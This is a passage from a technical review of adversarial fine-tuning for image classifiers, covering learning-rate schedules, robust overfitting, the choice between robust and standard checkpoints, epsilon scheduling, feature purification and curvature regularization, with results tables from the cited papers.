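On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by seven or eight points, so a developer who tracks only clean accuracy would miss the problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the same effect by following individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. Many images that had lost their robustness were still classified correctly when unaltered. Overfitting had moved the decision boundary closer to those images but not past them.

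The timing of the decline again points to the learning rate. On CIFAR-10 it followed the first cut in the rate, but on SVHN, where training started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, it began before any cut. Rice and colleagues suggest that the rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that larger budgets also made overfitting more severe, while the effect at 2/255 was fairly mild.

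On CIFAR-10, the overfitting happens late, at low learning rates, and delayed training keeps those epochs. This casts doubt on Gupta and colleagues' explanation for their gains, that delayed training generalizes better because the network doesn't overfit to irrelevant attacks early on. Their Wide ResNet results are consistent with late overfitting. Delaying the attacks added 1.2 points of robust accuracy, and stopping the delayed run about 40 epochs sooner added another 3.9.

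A short schedule of the right length can replace early stopping. Rice and colleagues trained a network with single-step attacks for 50 epochs, raising the learning rate to 0.2 and then lowering it to zero. The final weights had 46.8% robust accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with abrupt learning-rate cuts. The researchers didn't need to select a checkpoint because the run ended before robust accuracy declined. They warn that too few epochs leave the network undertrained and too many bring the overfitting back. The fast decay in the ten-epoch recipe plausibly works the same way, giving the network enough time at low learning rates to settle but too little to memorize the attacked training images.

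Rice and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, masking part of each image (cutout), and blending pairs of images (mixup) as alternatives to early stopping. None of these methods, run to the end of training, matched the 53.1% robust accuracy that a PreAct ResNet-18 reached when they used held-out images to decide when to stop. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

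Some failures to generalize do not come from a badly chosen schedule. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) examines adversarial prompt tuning, which trains a small set of prompt vectors while keeping a vision-language model's weights fixed. Robust loss was worse on new classes than on the training classes at every setting tried, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and runs of 50 to 200 epochs.

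### Optimizer, peak rate and warm-up

Small changes to the peak learning rate have little effect on robust accuracy, but large increases lower it. Rice and colleagues varied the starting rate of a PreAct ResNet-18 trained from scratch with SGD. The best robust accuracy in each run was 52.6% at a rate of 0.06, 53.3% at 0.1, 51.3% at 0.3 and 49.0% at 0.5. The rate after the cut mattered about as much, with 54.0% at 0.006 and 50.7% at 0.05. Making the first cut at epoch 60 instead of 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the extra 40 epochs at the high rate brought little benefit.

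All of these rates are for SGD, and similar values can be harmful with Adam. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) shows this in experiments on ordinary fine-tuning, where robustness means accuracy on shifted image collections, without an attacker. SGD at 0.001 was the standard setting, but AdamW, a common variant of Adam, caused catastrophic forgetting at the same rate, and models pre-trained on captioned images could not even fit the new training data. With AdamW at 0.00001, the damage was much milder. Jeddi and colleagues' peak rate of 0.0005 for Adam is close to the harmful 0.001, although their networks and data were different, so a developer with another architecture has good reason to test lower values.

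Published learning rates vary widely, even among recipes that use SGD and start from robust checkpoints. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which fine-tunes robust networks against new kinds of attack, uses 0.1 for the initial training and only 0.001 for fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tunes robust ImageNet networks on new datasets for 20 to 40 epochs, with a default rate of 0.05 that is cut tenfold a quarter of the way through training and again at three quarters. Learning new classes requires a larger change to the network than resisting another attack on familiar ones, and making an ordinary network robust is also a large change. A rate copied from a recipe for robust checkpoints could easily be too low for an ordinary one.

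A new output layer makes the learning rate harder to choose, because its weights start out random while the rest of the network, the backbone, is already trained. A single rate may be too low for the new layer or too high for the backbone. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* therefore uses separate learning rates for the two parts, and separate values of weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small. It does this in all its full fine-tuning runs, so it does not measure how much the separation helps.

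Two other recipes suggest that the gap between the rates should be large. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) fine-tunes robust networks for 20 epochs against an attacker who can spread a shared budget unevenly over the images. A rate of 0.1 worked better for training the last layer alone, and 0.01 for the whole network. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* also lowers its rate tenfold, to 0.005, for RoLI, which adversarially trains the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Because the output layer is already sensible when full fine-tuning starts, large steps are less useful and can undo more of what the network has learned.

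There is less evidence for warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training. *AccelAT* (2022) tested several schedules on the "free" method of adversarial training with a small ResNet-20. The one-cycle schedule, which raises the rate and then lowers it, cut training time by about half at similar accuracy. Schedules that only lowered the rate did about as well, which suggests the rise was not essential. However, those networks started from random weights, so there was no earlier learning to lose.

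Gupta and colleagues' runs are a better test of the slow start in the ten-epoch recipe, because their networks had already learned from clean images. The researchers switched to PGD at the full SGD learning rate of 0.1, with no warm-up. The training loss rose sharply right away, but the Wide ResNet still finished with higher clean accuracy than the one trained adversarially throughout. A sudden start apparently does no lasting harm when many epochs follow. With only ten epochs, the network has less time to recover, so a slow start may help more.

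### What a usable schedule must do

Adversarial fine-tuning needs its own learning-rate schedule. Resuming ordinary training from a checkpoint also restores the last, very low rate, which recreates the conditions under which late switches failed. The developer should reset the optimizer and raise the rate enough for the weights to change. For CIFAR-10 networks, a peak rate of 0.0005 with Adam has worked when starting from fully trained weights, and 0.1 with SGD when starting from partly trained ones. For other networks, these rates are starting points for a small search, and any new output layer should have a separate, higher rate.

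The learning rate then has to fall, and training has to end soon afterwards. The right moment to stop varies with the dataset and the budget, so the developer should hold out some training images, attack them with PGD after every epoch and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, checking 1,000 held-out images (2% of the training set) with the attack used in training adds about 2% to the compute for an epoch.

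The learning rate must also not fall before the network has learned the task. The risk of this is small when the classes stay the same but serious when they change. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned ordinary networks on a dataset of car models with a constant budget of 4/255. Accuracy on clean validation images did not pass 5% until around epoch 25, long after a ten-epoch schedule would have ended.

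## Fine-tuning on a new task and raising the perturbation gradually

The ten-epoch recipe fine-tuned CIFAR networks on classes they had already been trained to recognize. But an ImageNet checkpoint fine-tuned on a few thousand photographs of birds gets a new, random output layer and has to learn the species and robustness together. Three papers from 2023 found that this works much better from a robust checkpoint than from a standard one, and one of them called a robust checkpoint indispensable. Ngnawé and colleagues later showed that a standard checkpoint does far better if the perturbation budget starts at zero and grows during training.

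### The case for robust checkpoints

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) call robust pre-training "indispensable to downstream robustness" in *TWINS*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 for 60 epochs from three kinds of starting weights, using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. Caltech256 has 257 categories of mostly everyday objects, CUB-200 has 200 bird species and Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10.

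| Starting weights | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Standard checkpoint | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust checkpoint | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

The robust checkpoint is clearly the best starting point, but calling it "indispensable" is too strong. On the bird and dog datasets, switching from random weights to a standard checkpoint raised robust accuracy more than switching from the standard checkpoint to a robust one.

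TWINS is a method for fine-tuning robust checkpoints. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using their mean and spread. TWINS runs two copies of the network with shared weights, and each copy processes half of the adversarial images. One copy keeps the means and spreads from robust pre-training, while the other computes them from the current batch. On CIFAR-100, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 23.5% to 26.7%.

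Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, also tried TWINS from a standard checkpoint. Their own method, AutoLoRa, is based on the finding that the gradients for clean and adversarial images often point in nearly unrelated or even opposite directions. It adds a small set of extra weights, a LoRA branch, that learns from the clean images while the main network learns from the adversarial ones. The developer discards the branch after training. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on DTD, a collection of textures with only 2,760 training images.

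| Method | CIFAR-100, standard start | CIFAR-100, robust start | DTD, standard start | DTD, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 13.3% | 30.1% | 7.2% | 23.5% |
| TWINS | 26.2% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 24.9% |
| AutoLoRa | 27.2% | 32.7% | 9.6% | 27.3% |

On CIFAR-100, a better training method removed most of the gap between starting from a standard checkpoint and starting from a robust one. The plain baseline may also have been poorly tuned, since Xu and colleagues took its learning rate from the TWINS experiments, which mainly concerned robust checkpoints. On the small texture dataset, neither method helped much, but starting from a checkpoint pre-trained at a perturbation budget of only 1/255 raised robust accuracy above 20% with all three methods.

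The third paper, *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023), tested two transformers. The Vision Transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, and Swin is a variant that does this within small windows. Fine-tuning all of ViT's weights on CIFAR-10 gave 50.5% robust accuracy when starting from a standard-trained model and 51.6% when starting from a robust one. On Caltech256 the figures were 25.9% and 36.7%. Swin had a wider gap on both datasets.

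The standard-trained starting model did much worse when Hua and colleagues updated only a small part of the network. None of the five methods they tried exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256. Training only the new output layer gave less than 2% on either dataset, which means that the standard-trained network's fixed features contained almost nothing the layer could use for robust classification.

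This matters for their own method, robust linear initialization (RoLI), which begins by adversarially training only the output layer. From a robust Swin checkpoint, RoLI raised robust accuracy on Stanford Dogs from 24.8% to 45.6%. From a standard checkpoint, its first stage doesn't produce a useful starting point for the next. That stage also takes almost as long as adversarially training the whole network, because generating the attacks takes most of the time in both cases. In a 40-epoch test on Caltech256, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports 12.0 hours for the output layer alone and 13.5 hours for the whole network.

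### Suboptimal transfer and late learning

Ngnawé and colleagues studied standard-trained checkpoints because nearly all publicly available models are trained that way. They used six: ViT, Swin, ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and versions of ViT and ConvNeXt trained with CLIP, a method that learns by matching images to captions. They fine-tuned each on Caltech256, CUB-200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). Every run lasted 50 epochs and used seven steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. They tested the models against ten steps of APGD.

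They first held the perturbation budget constant, as is usual, and compared clean accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning. A budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and at 4/255 the smallest drop was 10%. They call this shortfall suboptimal transfer. Its size depended mostly on the dataset. It was smallest on Caltech256, whose classes look very different from one another, and largest on Aircraft, whose classes look alike. With Swin at 4/255, clean accuracy was 80.0% on Caltech256 and 7.7% on Aircraft, where guessing would give about 1%.

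In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With a constant perturbation budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, until about epoch 25 on Cars and until after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened this delay. Across runs, the correlation between the length of the delay and the loss of final accuracy was above 0.9.

A late start leaves fewer epochs for learning, and those epochs also have a lower learning rate. Ngnawé and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. Ignoring the warm-up at the start, the rate is half its peak at epoch 25 of 50 and about a third at epoch 30. A network that begins to learn aircraft after epoch 30 therefore resembles the CIFAR-10 networks that switched to adversarial examples too late. The correlation does not prove that the delay causes the poor result,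 since a hard task could cause both. A longer run with a constant budget would help separate these explanations, but Ngnawé and colleagues do not report one.

### The epsilon schedule

Their remedy is to let the network learn the classes first. Epsilon scheduling multiplies the target budget $\epsilon_g$ by a factor that depends on the epoch $t$:

$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_g \cdot \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1}\right)\right)$$

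The factor is 0 until epoch $T_1$, then rises linearly to 1 at epoch $T_2$ and stays there. If $T_1 = T_2$, the budget jumps from zero to the target at once.

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$, about a quarter and three quarters of the way through training. With a target of 4/255, the budget is zero at epoch 10, 10/25 of the target (1.6/255) at epoch 22, and 20/25 (3.2/255) at epoch 32. The last 13 or so epochs use the full 4/255.

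Both values came from Swin on Aircraft, the worst case of suboptimal transfer. In ordinary fine-tuning, that network reached 90% of its final accuracy at epoch 11, so 12 epochs are enough to learn the task. The average delay under a constant budget ended around epoch 37, so the schedule keeps the budget below full strength until then. The same two values were used for all the other networks and datasets.

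The schedule also saves some compute. Epochs with a zero perturbation budget need no attack, so if the program skips the attack steps in those epochs, a run takes about 316 standard-epoch equivalents by the K+1 rule instead of 400.

### Expected robustness

Two models with the same accuracy on clean images and at the full budget can behave differently in between. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

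$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon \, d\epsilon$$

They measure accuracy at every whole step of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, the result is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{a_0}{2} + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + \frac{a_4}{2}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy at a budget of $i/255$. A model that scored 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% would have an expected robustness of 60%.

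The curve of accuracy against perturbation size is often close to a straight line, so expected robustness is close to the average of clean and robust accuracy. A large gain on clean images can therefore raise it even when robust accuracy falls. For ResNet-50 on Caltech256 at 4/255, the schedule lowered robust accuracy from 40.0% to 34.7%, but expected robustness rose from 53.7% to 55.7% because clean accuracy rose by nine points. The measure suits settings where most inputs are unaltered or only mildly perturbed. An attacker who can use the whole perturbation budget has no reason to use less, so only accuracy at the target perturbation size matters against that attacker.

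### Gains and losses

The table averages the results of Ngnawé and colleagues over the six standard checkpoints. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the target budget.

| Dataset | 4/255, constant | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, constant | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 65.4% / 43.0% | 81.0% / 48.9% | 50.4% / 25.7% | 75.5% / 33.6% |
| CUB-200 | 47.2% / 23.6% | 77.4% / 34.6% | 19.5% / 5.3% | 70.2% / 17.4% |
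| Stanford Dogs | 46.0% / 18.8% | 70.8% / 21.5% | 20.0% / 5.7% | 59.0% / 8.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 25.7% / 14.2% | 82.4% / 45.3% | 4.7% / 2.5% | 77.3% / 28.5% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6.4% / 3.5% | 69.2% / 29.8% | 2.6% / 1.8% | 64.8% / 20.5% |

The schedule helps most where a constant perturbation budget fails. For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, accuracy rose from 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust with a constant budget to 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust with the schedule. Robust accuracy was still 31.4% under AutoAttack, so the robustness is not due to a weak test.

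Where a constant budget already works, scheduling mainly improves clean accuracy. For Swin on Caltech256, it raised clean accuracy from 80.0% to 85.4%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 57.2% to 56.4%. The constant budget gave higher robust accuracy at 4/255 in 9 of the 30 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, all on Caltech256, CUB-200 or Stanford Dogs and none with a CLIP network. The largest losses from scheduling were about five points. Scheduling improved clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations.

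The constant-budget baseline may be weaker than necessary. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by clean accuracy, in a 30-minute search that stopped unpromising runs early. If a network learns nothing for its first 25 epochs, such a search provides little basis for choosing a learning rate. They ran the search only for the constant budget and reused the settings for the schedule.

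Earlier ResNet-50 results from Liu and colleagues strengthen this doubt. Their experiments also started from a standard checkpoint and held the perturbation budget at 8/255, but used SGD, 60 epochs and a grid search.

| ResNet-50 at 8/255 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, Liu and colleagues | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Constant, Ngnawé and colleagues | 30.9% / 8.3% | 27.1% / 7.0% |
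| Scheduled, Ngnawé and colleagues | 59.5% / 8.7% | 50.9% / 6.9% |

Their constant-budget networks were about twice as robust as the scheduled ones, though less accurate on clean images. The comparison is rough because the test attacks and perhaps the checkpoints differed, but it suggests that for this network, careful tuning matters at least as much for robust accuracy as the schedule does. But the failures on Aircraft and Cars are so complete, and occur with so many networks, that the schedule probably does more there than make up for poor tuning.

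Robust checkpoints usually still give higher robust accuracy than standard ones at the target perturbation budget. A robust Swin fine-tuned on Aircraft at a constant 4/255 had 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 32.0% for a standard Swin fine-tuned with the schedule. Their clean accuracies were almost equal. Using the schedule with the robust Swin raised its clean accuracy by three points but lowered its robust accuracy by nearly seven.

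Cars is an exception. The CLIP ConvNeXt reached only 1.6% robust accuracy at a constant 4/255, but 74.1% with the schedule. The best of the four robust checkpoints reached 68.4%. This shows that a standard checkpoint can produce a very robust model on a new task, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robust pre-training is "indispensable". It doesn't show that ordinary pre-training is better, because CLIP's pre-training used about two billion captioned images, far more than the robust checkpoints had seen.

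### Why an abrupt switch collapses

On CIFAR-10, networks recovered after being switched directly from clean images to full-strength attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues tried the same switch with Swin on Cars by setting $T_1 = T_2$, and the network usually collapsed. The table lists some of the schedules they compared.

| Zero budget until | Full budget from | Clean / robust, 4/255 | Clean / robust, 8/255 |
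|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 0 | 60.2% / 31.9% | 6.5% / 3.2% |
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 50 | 82.3% / 40.3% | 75.4% / 19.9% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 5 | 64.2% / 29.5% | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 12 | 78.4% / 48.2% | 68.0% / 24.2% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.9% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 30 | 83.0% / 47.3% | 78.1% / 26.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.7% / 43.2% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| Epoch 25 | Epoch 25 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 0.8% |
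| Epoch 25 | Epoch 37 | 84.0% / 39.5% | 78.4% / 21.0% |

After a switch at epoch 12, the network collapsed and didn't recover in the remaining 38 epochs. A ramp of 12 to 18 epochs avoided the collapse, as did a seven-epoch ramp starting at epoch 5. In this test, reaching the full perturbation budget at epoch 30 gave about three or four points more robustness than the usual setting of 12 and 37, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

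The order of the budgets matters as well as their average size. Ngnawé and colleagues also drew a random budget between zero and the target for each epoch, which halves the average budget but allows strong attacks early in training. With this schedule, Swin reached only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy on Aircraft at a target of 4/255.

The random output layer could contribute to the slow start under a constant budget, since CIFAR-10 networks that switch midway keep their output layer. It can't explain the collapse at epoch 12, because by then the layer had trained on clean images for 12 epochs and the network was already accurate. A new layer also doesn't always cause trouble, since ViT had one when Hua and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 at a constant 8/255, and it finished with 87.9% clean accuracy.

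A shortage of data is more likely to be part of the explanation. CUB-200 has about 5,400 training images once validation images are set aside, so 50 epochs on it process as many images as five or six epochs on CIFAR-10. A network that needs a few CIFAR-10 epochs to recover from a sudden change would run out of training time. But most of the networks learned Caltech256 reasonably well at a constant perturbation of 4/255, even though it has only 57 training images per class.

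The similarity of the classes seems to matter too. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned two networks on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. With the perturbation held at 8/255, Swin reached 94.2% clean and 66.2% robust accuracy, and raising it gradually added only about three points to each. The networks had been pre-trained on such images, and coarse features are enough to tell the classes apart. Two car models may differ only in small details, which a perturbation can hide more easily.

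The learning rate may have been too high for such a sudden change. Under a cosine schedule, the rate at epoch 12 is still about 86% of its peak, while the ten-epoch recipe starts its adversarial stage at a fifth of the peak rate. In the late switches on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the rate was too low.

Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW, which may have made the change even more abrupt. AdamW divides each step by a running average of gradient size, which is small when the network already fits its clean training images well. When strong attacks suddenly produce large gradients, the average takes many batches to rise, and until then the steps can be several times larger than usual. This would explain why the collapse was worse after a later switch or with a larger budget, and why even a short ramp prevented it. The ten-epoch recipe avoids the problem because it resets Adam before the adversarial stage.

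Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Repeating the switch at epoch 12 with a fresh optimizer and a low, rising learning rate would test it. If training did not collapse, a developer could replace the long ramp with a short warm-up and train for more epochs at the full perturbation budget. Until then, the ramp is the safer choice on a small dataset with similar classes, because the abrupt switch has worked only where the dataset stayed the same.

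### Warm-ups, milder attacks and later work

Researchers had already tried raising the budget gradually when training from scratch. A linear warm-up raises it from zero from the start of training, which is the epsilon schedule with $T_1 = 0$. Ngnawé and colleagues report that Pang and colleagues found little benefit for ResNets in 2021, while Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found in 2023 that warm-up improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers. For Swin on Cars, a warm-up lasting all 50 epochs did much better than a constant budget but slightly worse than the full schedule. In fine-tuning, ResNets also gain clean accuracy, probably because a pre-trained network has useful features that it could lose.

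Ngnawé and colleagues also tested a schedule that automatically starts raising the perturbation budget when validation accuracy stops improving and continues until the end of training. With this schedule, Swin on Aircraft reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, slightly below the hand-set schedule. In robot control, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares two ways of raising the probability of a perturbation during fine-tuning. A steady linear increase harmed performance under normal conditions, and adjusting the probability to the robot's current performance reduced the harm.

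Altering the attack itself can also soften the change. In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) start from a network trained on clean images of the same dataset and try to make it more robust without losing any clean accuracy, for uses such as medical diagnosis. They train on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images so that the network doesn't forget the clean ones. Their attack also drops PGD's sign function, which moves every pixel by the same amount, and makes larger changes to the pixels that affect the loss most. They argue that this gives the network less irrelevant noise to learn. Epsilon scheduling, by contrast, accepts some loss of clean accuracy and ends at full strength.

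Recent work still uses a constant perturbation budget where data are plentiful. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet checkpoints on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with a budget of 8/255. One of their ViT models reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% robust accuracy under PGD-20, with no sign of the failures seen on Cars and Aircraft. They found that 5% of the weights received 68% of the adversarial gradient. Zeroing those weights lowered robust accuracy to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.5%.

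Wang and colleagues therefore update only the weights with the largest adversarial gradients, which they identify in one preliminary epoch. On ViT, this gave higher robust accuracy than updating all the weights, under all four attacks they tried. The method reduces memory use but not the computation for the attacks. Leaving most of the pre-trained weights unchanged might also protect a network on a small dataset, where strong attacks do the most damage, but their experiments don't test this because each of their datasets has at least 50,000 training images.

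## Why ordinary weights can help or hinder robust training

Starting from ordinary weights worked well on CIFAR-10 and badly on photographs of aircraft. One explanation is that an ordinary network already has most of the features a robust one needs, each with a small harmful part that adversarial training removes. Measurements of how networks change during training broadly support this. Other work shows that the removal is difficult because the loss rises steeply around each image, and because clean and adversarial images can move the same weight in opposite directions.

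### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove the first explanation for a simple kind of data and network, and test it on CIFAR-10. In their model, an image is a combination of a few pieces from a large dictionary:

$$x = Mz + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}\,\langle w^\star, z\rangle$$

The columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the pieces, which are perpendicular to one another. The vector $z$ gives the amount of each piece in the image, and only about $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero. The term $\xi$ is noise. The label $y$ is the sign of a weighted sum of the amounts in $z$, with weights of similar size.

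In a robust network, each neuron would detect one piece and ignore faint signals. After ordinary training, many neurons instead have weights of roughly this form, leaving out constants and small factors:

$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}$$

The first term detects piece $j$. The second, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other piece.

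Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and the mixture has a weight of size $\beta$ on each piece. A clean image of length 1 contains few pieces, with random signs, so the mixture adds only about $\beta$ to the neuron's input. An attacker can add a little of all 10,000 pieces at once, each with the harmful sign, so a perturbation of length 1 adds $\beta\sqrt{d}$, or $100\beta$. A perturbation a hundredth as long as the image therefore affects the mixture as much as the whole image does. Independently trained networks acquire the same mixture, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

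The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average, and every part of the mixture does. Training on clean images does little to remove it, since it barely affects their scores. Even a network that started with pure features would acquire the mixture during ordinary training. Adversarial images contain the harmful direction, so training on them removes it.

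The theorem covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer's weights learn. Ordinary training gives the network almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data, so overfitting does not cause the lack of robustness. Adversarial training from those weights with a single-step attack then gives almost perfect accuracy against every perturbation below a certain length. This adversarial training changes the weights by a fraction of their size that shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows.

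The step counts are also encouraging for short fine-tuning. In the main case, where $k = d^{0.36}$, the guarantee requires about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ ordinary steps but only about $d^{0.72}/\eta$ adversarial ones, at the same learning rate $\eta$. The proof does not cover deep networks or a change of task. It also always starts the adversarial phase from ordinary weights, so it doesn't show that they are a better start than random ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-10 tests, the two starts led to nearly the same robust accuracy.

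### How far the weights move

To test the idea on deep networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compared neurons' weights at different stages of training using absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most neurons, the similarity was about 0.2 or less between random and ordinary weights, and about 0.8 or more between ordinary and adversarially trained weights. The networks had apparently largely learned the features during ordinary training.

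Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 still differ by 63% of that length, which is a considerable change. The design of the ResNet-34 experiment also made small changes more likely. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the network adversarially, then froze its lower layers at those robust weights and reset the layers above. They trained the upper layers on clean images for 50 epochs and then on adversarial ones. They stopped once robust accuracy matched that of the first stage, because a longer run could change the neurons too much or even make two of them swap places. The result is good evidence that ordinary features in the upper layers have robust versions nearby, but the weights of a network that is ordinary throughout may have to change more.

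Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, also found that fine-tuning changed a network's features little, but they used images with Gaussian blur or noise instead of worst-case perturbations. They fine-tuned a ViT on 10,000 such images for up to ten epochs. Training with the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. They compared the network's representations of each image and its blurred copy using sparse autoencoders, which re-express internal signals as a small number of active features. The two representations were about as similar after fine-tuning as before.

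This cannot confirm feature purification, because blur and random noise are not chosen to point in the most harmful direction. The gains did not even carry over between blur and noise.

### Why the loss is steep around ordinary images

Near an image $x$, the loss after a small perturbation $r$ is approximately

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. Large values in $H$ mean high curvature, so the loss can rise much faster than the gradient at $x$ suggests.

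If the loss has a slope of 1 along a given direction and must rise by 1 to change the network's answer, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 when the curvature is zero. A curvature of 4 reduces that length to 0.5, and a curvature of 24 reduces it to 0.25.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 sharply reduced the curvature of the loss of an ordinary ResNet-18. Before fine-tuning, at a budget of 4/255, the network had 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD-20, because one step along the initial gradient is a poor attack when the gradient changes quickly. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The small gap suggests that the loss had become much closer to linear.

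To find out whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they fine-tuned ordinary networks without training on the loss of adversarial images. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), adds this penalty to the loss on clean images:

$$\left\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $z$ is a step of length 1 along the signs of the gradient, and $h$ sets how far away the second gradient is computed. The penalty is small when the gradient barely changes over that distance. Fine-tuning used Adam for 20 epochs, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Over the first five epochs, $h$ rose from zero to its full value. Later recipes have similar gradual starts.

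The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary training | CURE, 20 epochs from ordinary weights | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |

Lower curvature therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the robustness. The Wide ResNet kept 41.1% accuracy under a 100-step attack and 44.5% under an attack that does not use gradients, so its robustness is probably real. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not test it with AutoAttack, which appeared later.

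The CURE paper appeared two years before the ten-epoch recipe and already contained two ways to make an ordinary network robust in 20 epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues say they were the first to propose a robust fine-tuning method for non-robust pre-trained networks. That can be true only of fine-tuning on a new task, since CURE fine-tuned ordinary networks on the same dataset they had been trained on.

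### The tangent kernel before and after a switch

Another way to compare ordinary and robust networks is to ask how learning from one image affects the output for another. The neural tangent kernel measures this:

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ its weights. When the kernel's value is large, a weight change that raises the output for $x$ also raises it for $x'$. While the kernel stays constant, training amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features. When the kernel changes, the network is still learning features.

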